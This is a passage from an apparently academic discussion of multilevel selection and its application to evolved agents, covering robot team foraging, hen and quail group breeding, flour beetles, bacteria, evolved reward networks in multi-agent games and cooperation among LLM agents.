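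*Kin Selection, Group Selection, and the Varieties of Population Structure* (Birch, 2017) argues that kin selection and group selection, though formally equivalent, really do differ by degree, depending on how the population is structured. On this view, reshuffled teams are unusual because they have sharp boundaries but no extra relatedness inside them. *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection* (Krupp, 2024) goes further and argues that each trait has one proper level of selection, the one that correctly identifies the causes.

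The orchard gives some support to Krupp's emphasis on causes. The Price equation and contextual analysis always agree about the total change, so measuring that total can't decide between them. But they suggest different predictions about what would happen if the program grouped agents differently. For independent pickers under individual credit, sorting agents into like-with-like teams raises the Price equation's between-team term from 0.2V to 1.0V but leaves the total at 1.0V. Sorting therefore doesn't speed up selection here, as it would if the between-team term measured what teams contribute. For shared help, sorting raises the total from 0.2V to 5.0V. An experimenter can test the effect of grouping by changing how agents are matched, or by moving an agent to another team and checking whether it leaves more copies. Such transfers are necessary if all teammates are clones, because an agent's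 own trait then never differs from its team's average and the regression can't separate their effects.

There is also a factual question about what repeated selection can build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two meanings of "adaptation". In the broad sense, it is any trait that selection has favoured, such as the dark colouring of peppered moths, which already existed and became more common when their surroundings changed. In the narrower, "engineering" sense, it is an improved design that has built up over many steps and goes beyond the original range of variation, like the specialised beaks of Darwin's finches. Maynard Smith declined to call models like Wilson's "group selection", largely because their groups lacked the lasting structure needed for designs to build up at the group level.

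He and Wilson could both be right about reshuffled teams, since the spread of helpers needs only group selection in the broad sense. But group selection in that sense may not produce an engineered team. If the agents have five fixed roles, selection leaves the share of complete teams at 3.8 per cent, however often those teams win. In the same random teams, selection can build a flexible agent step by step, provided that each step has a positive average effect. The resulting team may work together very well, but the design accumulates in the individual agent.

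## Experiments that selected groups and then mixed their members

The robot experiment by Waibel and colleagues comes closest to the orchard. It compared four ways of breeding teams. In one, the program chose parents by their team's results but assembled every new team from members of many old ones. Researchers have also selected groups of hens, quail, beetles and bacteria, but most of these experiments housed relatives together or founded each new group from very few parents. These differences largely explain why some experiments succeeded and others produced little change.

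### Robots foraging for tokens

Ten simulated two-wheeled robots search an arena half a metre square for tokens and push them to a strip along one wall. One robot can move a small token, but a large token takes at least two, which have to line up with each other before and during the push. A small neural network controls each robot, and the robot's 256-bit genome encodes the network's 32 weights. The robots don't learn during their lives.

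Each population had 100 teams of ten. Each team played ten three-minute trials. The program averaged the team's scores and then chose parents in proportion to those averages, as in the orchard.

Two of the four algorithms bred one new genome and copied it ten times to make a team of clones. One chose the parents by the robots' own scores, the other by team scores. The remaining two algorithms bred each of the ten members separately. Under individual selection, the program chose each member's parents from the whole population by their own scores. Under team selection, it chose old teams by their total scores and took a random member from each as a parent, which combines team credit with full reshuffling. The program seldom recombined two parents' genomes, so the ten robots in a new team typically came from about ten different old teams.

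Waibel and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times for 300 generations on each of three tasks, then tested the best team from every run another 1,000 times. The last column of the table also shows which kind of token the teams collected a larger share of.

| Team members | Selection by | Small tokens only | Large tokens only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Individual score | Middle | Highest | Highest, large |
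| Clones | Team score | Middle | Highest | Highest, large |
| Bred separately | Individual score | Highest | Lower | Lower, small |
| Bred separately | Team score | Lowest | Lower | Lower, large |

When there were only small tokens, each token gave one point to the robot that brought it in. Mixed teams under individual selection came close to the maximum score, while mixed teams under team selection did worse than all the others. Waibel and colleagues explain that good genomes can be in bad teams and bad genomes in good ones, so team selection favours good genomes only indirectly.

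For additive traits, a robot's own contribution in a team of n makes up only 1/n of the team score that decides how many copies it leaves. In teams of ten, selection for foraging skill is therefore a tenth as strong under team credit as under individual credit. Mutation was equally strong in both cases, because the program flipped each bit with a probability of 0.05, or about 13 bits in every copy. Weaker selection removes fewer of the harmful changes, so we would expect robots selected under team credit to end up less skilled.

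Running ten trials per team helped little, because each team kept the same members throughout. If the program had formed new teams for every trial, the accuracy of a robot's score would have risen from 0.32 to 0.73 for an additive trait, with no extra trials. This would directly help a program that keeps only the top-ranked robots. It would help less if the program copied robots in proportion to their scores, because a robot's own contribution would still be only a tenth of its average score.

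The mixed populations had another advantage over the clones, since they contained 1,000 different genomes instead of 100. Waibel and colleagues therefore repeated the task with mixed populations of only 100 robots and gave the clone teams one trial instead of ten. Mixed teams under individual selection then did no better than clones, so their earlier lead probably came from trying more genomes. Mixed teams under team selection still did worst.

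### Shared tokens and private tokens

In the second task, every large token gave one point to each of the ten team members, whoever had pushed it. Teammates always had equal scores, so individual credit was the same as team credit, and the two kinds of mixed team did not differ significantly. Clones did better than both, and their best scores were up to 70 per cent higher.

Equalising the number of genomes did not close this gap. In a further control, Waibel and colleagues also changed who received the points, giving five to each of the two robots that pushed a token and none to the rest, which kept the total at ten. Individual selection now produced better mixed teams than team selection did, but cloned teams still did best. This may be because a cloned robot only has to work with copies of itself, whereas a robot in a mixed team has nine different partners that change every generation.

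The experiment cannot separate these two difficulties, because none of the four algorithms copied a mixed team whole. Copying whole teams would have kept teammates different from each other but stopped them from changing partners every generation. If these teams had caught up with the clones, we could have blamed the reshuffling. If they had stayed behind, the variety of partners would have been the more likely cause.

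The third task offered six small tokens and four large ones, and used the original scoring rules. A large token was worth ten points to the team, more than all six small tokens together, but a robot could earn a point from a small token without sharing it. The two kinds of mixed team again had similar total scores (P = 0.490, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time). But teams under individual selection collected a larger share of the small tokens than of the large ones, while those under team selection collected a larger share of the large ones, even though the program reshuffled the teams every generation.

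Team credit therefore favoured the more useful behaviour, but the teams gained little from it. If the total scores were equal, the two kinds of mixed team differed by at most 0.6 large tokens per trial, because six small tokens cannot make up for more than that. Twenty runs don't prove that the scores were equal, but they show no sign of a large benefit. When Waibel and colleagues equalised the number of genomes and credited only the robots that pushed, individual selection again produced better mixed teams than team selection. Where a program can measure who contributed, rewarding the contributors directly may work better than rewarding the whole team.

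They also changed the scoring partway through a run. For 300 generations, individual selection in mixed teams rewarded only the robots that pushed a large token, and the robots came to collect a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The program then shared the points among all ten members. By generation 500, the preference had reversed and team scores had fallen. The robots still collected some large tokens, apparently because their simple networks could not reliably tell the two sizes apart.

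Waibel and colleagues attribute this collapse to the advantage that robots collecting small tokens had over their teammates, but that advantage alone isn't enough to explain it in randomly formed teams. Under Wilson's condition, a behaviour can spread in such teams if it raises the robot's own score, even if its teammates gain more. Working on large tokens probably lowered a robot's score in absolute terms, because it took at least two robots and earned each of them no more than a small token would have. It was therefore probably what Wilson calls strong altruism, which can persist in random teams under team credit but not under individual credit.

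They conclude that team selection in mixed teams "cannot be recommended" for cooperative tasks that don't require specialisation. They did not test tasks that reward specialisation, or teams whose members are related but not identical.

### Direct and social effects

The geneticist Bruce Griffing had developed a general theory of such cases four decades earlier. In *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I* (1967), he modelled each genotype as having a direct effect on its own performance and an "associate" effect on the others in its group. Breeders now usually call the associate effect a social effect.

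In the orchard, let D be an agent's direct effect on its own harvest and S its effect on the harvest of each teammate. The agent affects itself once and its teammates n − 1 times, so its total effect is

T = D + (n − 1)S.

Suppose some agents shove others away from the trees. A shover picks 4 more apples, but each of its four teammates picks 2 fewer, so the team picks 4 fewer in total. In random teams, shovers get shoved as often as everyone else, so under individual credit they leave more copies. Once every agent shoves, each picks 16 apples instead of 20. Under team credit, shoving dies out because it lowers the team's total.

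The theory also applies to the helpers from the earlier section. A helper's direct effect on itself, D, is b/n − c. It also adds b/n to each of its n − 1 teammates, so its total effect, T, is b − c. With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 5, D is −0.4 and T is +2, which is why helpers declined under individual credit but spread under team credit.

The population's average harvest changes in step with the average of T. How fast it changes depends on the covariance between T and the score that decides copying. In random teams, these covariances are

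- individual credit: Var(D) + (n − 1)Cov(D, S)
- team credit, with the team average as the score: Var(T)/n.

Team credit cannot lower the expected average, because a variance cannot be negative. Individual credit can lower it if agents that do well for themselves tend to harm their teammates, which makes Cov(D, S) negative. Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk (2007) extended the theory to all levels of selection and relatedness in *Multilevel selection 1*. In their framework, selection among groups always gives a positive response, while selection among individuals may give a negative one. *A general definition of the heritable variation* later defined heritable variance as the variance in the heritable quantity that determines the population's average, which is T in the orchard.

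This guarantee covers only the direction of the expected change, so chance can still lower the average in a small population. It also doesn't ensure that selection finds the best outcome. In the two-gates example, pairs with team credit settled on the worse gate if most agents already used it, although their average score never fell.

The guarantee also fails if team size changes. Griffing (1968), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II*, showed that neither individual nor group selection ensures an improvement when the groups selected and the groups evaluated differ in size. Suppose a milder shover gains 4 apples and makes each teammate lose 0.8. It raises a pair's total by 3.2 apples but lowers the total of a team of ten by 3.2. An experimenter who selected pairs and then put the agents into teams of ten would therefore have selected a harmful trait. *The prospects of selection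 for social genetic effects to improve welfare* notes that social effects are probably smaller in larger groups for most traits, which would reduce the problem.

A program can also combine individual and team credit by scoring each agent on its own harvest plus g times its teammates' total harvest, where g = 0 is individual credit and g = 1 is team credit. Helping with b = 3 and c = 1 changes the helper's score by −0.4 + 2.4g, so helpers spread once g exceeds 1/6. The stronger shover declines only at a larger weight, because shoving changes its score by 4 − 8g, which is negative once g exceeds 1/2.

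Griffing (1969), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups*, developed an index that weights direct and associate performance to give the largest possible improvement. Choosing the best weights requires estimates of the direct and social effects. Team credit needs no such estimates, but improvement can be slow when groups are random.

### Hens and quail in shared cages

Laying hens in shared cages may peck one another, sometimes to death. A hen's direct effect on survival reflects how well she avoids becoming a victim, and her social effect reflects the harm she does to others. Selecting the hens that survive longest can therefore favour aggressive birds.

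*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an experiment with White Leghorns that began in 1982. Muir housed each sire family, meaning the offspring of one cock, together in a shared cage and selected or rejected the whole family. An unselected control line lived in single-bird cages. Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, close to the 9.1 per cent in the control line. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

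Egg production also rose, from 91 to 237 eggs a year for each hen placed in a cage. Most of this increase came from hens living longer. They survived an average of 348 days of the year instead of 169, while eggs per hen per day rose from 0.52 to 0.68.

The hens in each group in this experiment were related. A companion paper by Craig and Muir (1996), also titled *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, likewise describes selection on the group performance of a bird's kin. As in other livestock, relatedness makes a group's record a better guide to its members' genes. The results show that selecting groups of relatives can work very quickly, but not how well selection would have worked with hens assigned to cages at random.

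A later experiment came closer to testing the difference. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel selected quail for weight at 43 days, counting dead birds as weighing zero. They housed one line in cages of 16 birds with the same father, and the other in cages where no two birds shared a father. In both lines, they chose individual birds by estimated breeding value, a prediction of the bird's genetic contribution to its offspring.

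These predictions use relatives' records, so when relatives share a cage, the predictions also reflect how well the cage did. In this experiment, that was roughly equivalent to g = 0.23, while g was zero in the random cages. The kin line gained 1.30 grams per selection step (about five steps per generation), and the random line gained 0.13 grams, which was not clearly different from zero. In the later steps, fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6 per cent of the kin line and 8.5 per cent of the random line.

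The random line underwent individual selection, though it can be mistaken for group selection in random groups. Housing relatives together therefore both gave the cage's performance some weight and made cage-mates more alike genetically. The experiment did not test selection of whole cages of unrelated quail, which would have been the equivalent of team credit with reshuffling.

We can estimate what that missing treatment would have achieved from the genetic variances reported in the paper. The direct effects have a variance of 24.6, the social effects have a variance of 1.04, and their covariance is −1.2. With 15 cage-mates, the variance of T is

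24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6.

Individual selection depends on a covariance of only 24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6. Each quail has a small social effect on each of 15 other birds, and together these effects make the heritable variance (222.6) larger than the variance in the weights themselves (about 165 in random cages). The same effect may explain why the first generations of caged hens responded by more than their selection differential, which would be impossible for a trait that depends only on a bird's own genes.

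Given the paper's selection intensity and its correlation between cage-mates' non-genetic effects, selecting whole random cages should have raised weight by about 0.56 grams per step. That is nearly five times the roughly 0.12 grams expected from individual selection in random cages, but less than a third of the 1.8 grams the paper predicted for the kin line. Reshuffling would therefore not have prevented progress, although keeping relatives together would have made it much faster.

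The paper also suggests how little weight the group may need. For these quail, a g of 0.2 gives most of the benefit of full group selection even when cage-mates are unrelated. Reaching nearly the full benefit with unrelated birds requires a g of about 0.8, whereas 0.2 is already enough with half-siblings. (The abstract makes the more generous claim that 0.2 is nearly optimal whatever the composition of the groups.)

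Wade, Bijma and colleagues (2010), in *Group selection and social evolution in domesticated animals*, describe social effects as a source of "hidden heritability" that breeders can use only with suitable population structure and information from relatives. Griffing's result suggests that selecting among random teams of evolved agents can also use this variation, but an experimenter will need many more games to do so efficiently if the agents are unrelated.

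### Beetles with one parent population

Michael Wade selected whole populations of flour beetles in *Group Selection Among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976). He founded each population with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment, the largest populations supplied the founders of the next set, and in another, the smallest did. In a control treatment, every population founded one successor, so natural selection acted only within populations.

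The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. Flour beetles eat eggs and pupae, so behaviour that helps one beetle survive can reduce the size of its population. The treatments with selection among populations responded within three or four rounds, and at times differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. Selection among populations could therefore change a trait even while selection within them was reducing it.

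Wade founded each new population with only 16 beetles, so he did not keep populations whole, but all 16 came from the same parent population. This makes his design a propagule pool, unlike the orchard's migrant pool.

In Slatkin's equations, the variance in gene frequency among new populations depends on how they are founded. Sixteen founders carry 32 copies of each gene, so with a migrant pool the variance is 1/32 of its maximum, or about 3 per cent, in every round. With a propagule pool and no selection or further drift, it builds up to about 25 per cent after nine rounds, which would give selection among populations about eight times as much variance to act on. This comparison doesn't predict the beetles' exact response, but it suggests that Wade's selection succeeded partly because founders from different populations weren't mixed. His result is therefore not evidence that selection would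 have worked as well with beetles from a common pool.

### Bacteria pooled and dealt out again

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) mixed their groups in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*. They engineered two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, producers and non-producers. Producers release a molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in surrounding cells of either strain. Non-producers benefit without spending resources to make the molecule, so they grow faster than producers in the same group.

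The researchers grew many groups in the presence of the antibiotic, pooled the cells, and used small samples from the pool to found new groups. Groups with more producers grew larger, so producers could become a smaller share of each mixed group and still become more common in the whole population. Because the founding samples were very small, the groups differed enough for this to happen without anyone sorting producers together.

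In an invented example with two founding cells, suppose half the cells in the pool are producers and each founding cell leaves the following number of descendants.

| Founders of the group | Share of groups | Descendants per producer | Descendants per non-producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two producers | 25% | 90 | – |
| One of each | 50% | 80 | 100 |
| Two non-producers | 25% | – | 10 |

In a mixed group, the non-producer leaves more descendants. But each cell is equally likely to have either kind of partner, so a producer leaves (90 + 80)/2 = 85 descendants on average and a non-producer leaves (100 + 10)/2 = 55. After pooling, producers make up 61 per cent of all cells, up from 50 per cent.

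With 20 founders, about 96 per cent of groups would start with between 6 and 14 producers. Hardly any group would lack the molecule, and non-producers would usually do better than producers. The same effect of group size made help harder to sustain in larger orchard teams under individual credit.

Chuang and colleagues chose each group's founders at random, so no group came from a single parent group or kept the same members. But the bacteria multiplied many times before the next pooling, and each founder filled its group with its own descendants. In a group with two founders, a producer's molecule protected many copies of that producer. An orchard agent plays only one game with four agents from other groups, so this experiment is not direct evidence about reshuffling after every game. It shows that random founding alone doesn't prevent the spread of a trait that puts its carriers at a disadvantage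 within their group, even when nobody selects groups by hand.

### Taking microbial communities apart

A microbial community's performance can depend on its combination of species. Sara Mitri's group at the University of Lausanne has tried to select communities that break down pollutants. In *Novel Artificial Selection Method Improves Function of Simulated Microbial Communities*, Vessman and colleagues (2023) compared two existing selection methods with a new one called disassembly, which takes communities of known composition apart and regularly changes which species are together. This keeps the communities different from one another and tests many combinations.

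The group then tested the approach in the laboratory. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Selection Improves Pollutant Degradation by Bacterial Communities*, started with 29 random communities of four species each. They grew the communities for four days, selected the ten that degraded an industrial pollutant best, and rearranged their species into 29 new communities. Every new community started with equal amounts of its four species. After 18 rounds, the best community degraded the pollutant better than the best one from the first round.

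The best community after 18 rounds included species that degraded the pollutant well, species that did badly alone but improved the community's performance, and species that contributed nothing. Those that contributed nothing resemble Gatherer D, which left as many copies as its more useful teammates under team credit. Selection on a community's total performance does not directly favour removing a member that does no harm.

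Most of the species had changed little from their ancestors, so the improvement came mainly from finding better combinations. Full reshuffling would tend to lose such combinations. Twelve species, for example, can form 495 different communities of four, so a random draw would recreate a particular one about once in 500 attempts.

But Arias-Sánchez and colleagues reshuffled the species only partly. They made the new communities similar in composition to the most successful old ones, while changing some members to explore new combinations. The cells did not stay together, but the new communities kept many of the same species. An experimenter with evolved agents could do the same by recording which types made up a good team and making new copies of most of those types, even if the original agents never played together again.

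## What was selected in the experiments that evolved altruistic motivations

The researchers who bred bacterial communities kept part of a good team by recording which species had been in it. Wang and colleagues did so by dividing each learning agent into two networks and breeding them separately. The policy network chooses actions, and the reward network computes an internal reward that the policy network learns from. All five members of a team used the same reward network. The agents came to help one another, although the program drew five new policies for every game.

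### The games and the reward network

In both games, five players collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps, and each apple is worth one point. Cleanup closely resembles the orchard. Waste builds up in an aquifer away from the apple field, and the dirtier the water, the more slowly apples grow, until none grow at all. An episode starts with no apples and water too dirty for any to grow, so someone has to clean, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples are nearby, and not at all in an area that players have stripped bare. A player who leaves some apples to keep the area productive may lose them to the next player who comes by.

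Players can also tag one another, which costs the tagger one point and the target 50. They could use this to punish free riders.

A policy network learns from the sum of the player's own points and the internal reward. To compute the internal reward, the reward network takes in five numbers, one for each player, with the player's own number always first. In the version that worked best, each number is a fading record of the points that player has earned. At every step the program multiplies the old value by 0.975 and adds any new points, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. If f stands for the five numbers, the internal reward is

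u = v₁ · max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ · max(0, w₂·f + b₂).

Here w₁ and w₂ contain five weights each, so the whole network consists of 14 numbers. Learning never changes them, but evolution does.

With suitable weights, a player gets a reward whenever its teammates earn points. If the internal reward adds a fraction g of the teammates' points, the earlier calculation for mixed individual and team credit applies. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent learns to help once g exceeds 1/6, even though helping lowers its own harvest.

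A second version replaced the record of past points with each player's prediction of the points it would earn. It generally did worse and was less stable, probably because the predictions are of little use until the players learn to make them.

### Three ways to assign reward networks

The population contained 50 policies, and the program ran 500 games in parallel, drawing new players for each one. Wang and colleagues compared three main arrangements.

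The experiments used three arrangements. In the first, every agent had its own reward network, and the program matched agents at random. In the second, agents also had their own reward networks, but the program matched them assortatively, ranking them by how cooperative they had recently been and grouping agents of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking counted the steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it measured how far an agent's return was below the average of all players, so an agent that was just bad at collecting apples would also count as cooperative. In the third arrangement, the reward networks had their own population. For each episode, the program drew one reward network, gave it to all five players, and matched the policies at random.

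| Reward networks | Matching | Total return in Cleanup | Total return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Tends to 0 | Tends to 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| One per team | Random | Very high | Very high |

Five players in Harvest get a return of 400 if they all collect apples as fast as they can. The shared networks also did as well as a reward function, based on people's dislike of inequality, that some of the same researchers had earlier helped to design by hand.

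Assortative matching did not help agents without reward networks. An agent that cleans gets better teammates in its next episode, but reinforcement learning only counts rewards within the current one, so the agent learns to leave the cleaning to others, whoever its teammates are. Matching can only favour a disposition to help if that disposition survives learning. One encoded in a reward network does, because the network's parameters stay fixed while the agent learns.

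Wang and colleagues expected separate networks to fail under random matching, because evolutionary theory predicts no altruism there. That prediction holds for strong altruism, but Wilson's condition allows weak altruism to spread. The moderate improvement in Harvest could mean that some restraint benefited the agent that showed it, though the paper doesn't measure the gains and losses needed to tell. Tagging also affected the results, since agents with separate networks tagged each other more in Harvest than agents with the best shared networks did. Each tag takes 51 points from the team's total, so eight tags would cancel a harvest of 400.

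### What the program copied, and on whose score

In the shared arrangement, the program copied each policy according to its own return, and each reward network according to the total return of the five players who used it. Both scores were running averages. After each episode, the program multiplied the old score by 0.999 and added 0.001 times the new return, so a score mainly reflected the last thousand or so episodes.

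Over a thousand episodes, a reward network is paired with many different teams. Each of the 50 policies takes part in about 100 episodes, and fewer than one in 2,000 of the 2.1 million possible line-ups is ever used. The score therefore measures the network's average effect across teams, and no line-up is copied, however well it did.

Wang and colleagues call the policies the lower-level units of evolution and the reward networks the higher-level units. They add that their model "does not correspond to the prototypical case of that theory", because policies keep being paired with different reward networks. A more basic difference is that a reward network is a small replicator that the program places in all five players at once, rather than a group made of policies in the way a herd is made of deer. Wang and colleagues compare it to a cultural norm, which can spread through the success of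 groups that follow it, and to plasmids, pieces of DNA that bacteria can pick up from one another.

The arrangement also resembles cooperative coevolution, since policies and reward networks each compete only among themselves. But selection among policies still favours free riding. In Cleanup, a player that gathers while its teammates clean earns more points than they do, so the program is more likely to copy its policy, even though all five players have the same reward network.

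Learning probably prevents this from undoing the cooperation. A copied policy starts with its parent's habits but keeps learning from the shared reward, and the program waited four million steps, or 4,000 episodes, before evolving it further. Selection could still favour policies that respond poorly to the shared reward, for example because they learn slowly. The program evolved the learning rate, selecting on individual return, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether selection had this effect.

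### Why sharing strengthens selection

Suppose that some reward networks make their players help and others don't. If each agent has its own network, random matching leaves only a fifth of the variance between teams. If the team shares one network, it has either five helpers or none. All of the variance V then lies between teams, and there is no variance within teams for selection to act on. The Price equation reduces to

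w̄Δp = (b − c)V.

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 2V. The table compares it with other arrangements for teams of five.

| Reward networks | Matching | Score | Between teams | Within teams | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent | Random | Own return | +0.4V | −0.8V | −0.4V |
| One per agent | Random | Team return | +0.4V | 0 | +0.4V |
| One per agent | Like with like | Own return | +2.0V | 0 | +2.0V |
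| One per team | Random | Team return | +2.0V | 0 | +2.0V |

If a fifth of the networks produce help at the start, one round of copying raises their share to 21.6 per cent when teammates share a network, and to 20.3 per cent under team credit with separate networks. If the program copies networks in proportion to score, those that produce help reach a 99 per cent share after about 63 rounds with shared networks and about 320 with separate ones.

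The cloned robots had the same advantage, but cloning also made their teams uniform. Here only 14 numbers are the same in every player, and the players' policies can differ.

When a team shares one network, it makes no difference whether the program scores that network by the team's total return or by the average of the five individual returns. If all teams are the same size, the total is always five times the average, so both scores rank the networks in the same order, and copying in proportion to either gives the same number of copies. If team sizes varied, the total would favour networks that happened to get large teams. The return of one player picked at random would also be right on average, though noisier. A group score for a shared network therefore amounts to the average result for everyone who carries it. For separate networks, switching from own return to team return changes −0.4V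 to +0.4V.

### What the comparison leaves open

Wang and colleagues ran versions of every row in that table except the second, which combines separate networks with team credit. Their shared arrangement differs from separate networks under random matching in both who carries a network and whose return counts, so the results don't show that sharing is necessary. In the linear example, team credit alone would be enough for help to spread, though more slowly.

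The missing arrangement might have been practical. Scoring each agent over a thousand episodes with changing teammates would almost eliminate the effect of luck in which teammates it drew, raising the accuracy of its score from 0.45 to 0.998 for an additive trait. But team returns also vary for reasons unrelated to the networks, and one network among five has only a fifth of the effect of a network shared by the whole team. Distinguishing two networks equally well would therefore take 25 times as many episodes per network. Because each episode would test five networks instead of one, the total number of episodes would rise only about fivefold.

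The experiments also never kept the same five policies together over many episodes, so we can't tell whether reward networks suited to a particular team would have done better than networks that had to work in any team.

The linear example also assumes that a reward network affects how much agents help in the same games that the program uses to score it. In the experiment this was only partly true, because a reward network works largely by changing what policies learn, and policies carry that learning into later episodes. If there are as many reward networks as policies, as in the paper's pseudocode, a policy's next episode is paired with a different reward network 49 times out of 50. A network that trains policies to clean therefore raises other networks' scores almost as much as its own.

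A network gets a special benefit to its own score only from what it changes within the episode. Such an effect is possible because the policy network receives its latest internal reward as an input and can respond immediately. But the paper doesn't measure the size of this effect, so 2V is best treated as an upper limit.

This makes it harder to say how much of the cooperation came from selection. If the initial reward networks favoured teammates on average, policies could have learned to help without any selection among networks. One could check this by giving each team a shared network but copying the networks at random.

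Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included such a control in an experiment without teams. Their 20 agents all used the same language model to solve arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced its prompt with an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in 25 rounds. When the program instead removed and copied agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, the second rise could be due to chance, or it could mean that about half of the first rise came from the way the language model rewrites prompts.

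The networks that Wang and colleagues evolved do show some evidence of selection. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₁ and v₂, ended up close to zero, while in Harvest both became large, with opposite signs. There is no reason to expect random copying to produce a different pattern in each game. Wang and colleagues suggest that in Cleanup it was enough for players to find their teammates' rewards rewarding, while Harvest needed a more complicated rule to keep players from taking too many apples.

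### Weights for teammates who keep changing

By contrast, the ten first-layer weights, which multiply the players' records, were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that random matching puts little pressure on these weights to specialise.

The network has four inputs for teammates, and the second might describe one policy in this episode and a different one in the next. Weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 therefore give the same reward on average as four weights of 0.2, as long as the sum inside the max stays positive. Selection can act on the total weight given to teammates, but it has little effect on how the network divides that total among them. Selection was limited in the same way with fixed roles in reshuffled teams, where it could not favour an agent for suiting one particular partner.

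Random matching can't be the whole explanation, though. The player's own record is always the first input, so its weight could specialise whoever the teammates were. The formula also leaves some parameters undetermined under any kind of matching. Doubling w₁ and b₁ and halving v₁, for example, leaves the internal reward unchanged. And where v₂ is close to zero, as in Cleanup, the five weights in w₂ have almost no effect and can drift. Testing the explanation would require evolving reward networks in lasting teams whose members always occupied the same inputs, and checking whether the weights became more specialised.

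### Internal rewards in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues' Capture the Flag experiment came closer to the combination that Wang and colleagues left out. Each agent had its own table of internal rewards, which evolved through selection on match results, with changing teammates. The table covered 13 events, such as capturing the flag, seeing a teammate capture it, or being tagged by an opponent.

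The evolved rewards changed as the agents improved. Early in training, an agent got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end, which fits the larger penalty.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared agents that learned from the video game's standard points with otherwise identical agents that learned from evolved internal rewards. They tested both in a version of the game without opponents, where two players collect flags. Pairs with the standard points scored 14 flags per match on average, and pairs with evolved rewards scored 23. Each pair consisted of two copies of one agent, however, so this test doesn't show how well the evolved rewards worked with unfamiliar partners.

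These results don't show that costly help can evolve, because the program gave players no reason to put themselves ahead of their team. Teammates won or lost together, so an agent that guarded the base while its partner scored lost nothing. Every table also started with positive rewards for a teammate's successes, so evolution only had to adjust them. Separate reward schemes are also less of a handicap in small teams. In the linear example, a team of two with separate schemes and team credit would give selection for help a strength of 1.0V, which is half that of a shared scheme instead of a fifth.

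Selection was based on ratings that modelled a team's strength as the sum of its members' individual strengths. An agent could therefore raise its rating by helping most partners win, but the ratings could not capture whether two particular agents played unusually well together.

### Later experiments: rewards, prompts and shared rules

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) places the work of Wang and colleagues among methods that change agents' rewards to reflect social preferences. Evolution is only one way to choose such rewards. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) uses a rule fixed in advance, in which an agent adds other agents' rewards to its own, weighted by how similar their genotypes are. If two agents' genotypes match in three of four positions, each adds three quarters of the other's reward to its own, which removes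 the dilemma in the paper's example.

That weight counts all similarity between two agents, whereas relatedness in Hamilton's rule counts only similarity above the population average. If each position has two equally common variants, two unrelated agents match at half of their positions on average. They would learn to weight each other's rewards by one half, although their relatedness is zero. This weighting can therefore make learners cooperate where selection on individual returns would not favour cooperation.

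*LERO* (2025) evolves rewards in the form of computer code, which a language model writes and improves over several rounds. The reward function carries over from one round to the next. But in the example task, one agent guides another to a target, so it tests coordination rather than help that leaves the helper worse off.

Other recent experiments let users or programs copy the instructions that language-model agents follow. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who repeatedly play in randomly drawn groups. Each user has a "genotype" consisting of a language model and an attitude, Selfish or Collective. A user compares its payoff with that of another random user and is more likely to copy that user's genotype if the other did better. It does not copy the particular strategy that the model wrote. In larger groups,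 the population settled on mostly Selfish genotypes, and total payoffs were low.

We would expect this from the theory of random teams. In the experiments' public goods game, a player gives up 1 unit to add 2 units to a pot shared equally by the group. The contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four and only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so contributing is strong altruism in both if nobody reacts to it. Strategies can react over the 20 rounds, but in a large group one player's contribution hardly changes what the others see.

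Willis and colleagues let each agent play only four games per generation, partly to preserve the luck of being in a good group, which they describe as the signal that multilevel selection acts on. When benefits are linear, this luck doesn't favour Collective agents, because under random matching they are no more likely than Selfish agents to get good groups. Playing fewer games therefore makes the comparison between the two types noisier without changing which does better on average.

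Helping others at a loss to oneself can still spread when selection acts on each agent's own returns, if agents know how others have behaved. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes 12 agents that meet in random pairs, never the same pair twice. In each meeting, one agent may give up some of its resources, and the other receives twice that amount. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survive, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

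Donations go entirely to the partner, so without reputation they would be strong altruism. But donors learn how their partner has treated others, and can refuse to help an agent that never gives. Generous agents may then receive more help than selfish ones even though the pairs are random. This is assortment between giving and receiving help, which Fletcher and Doebeli's condition allows without any sorting of teams. Cooperation grew across ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment can't rule out that the changes came from the way models rewrite strategies.

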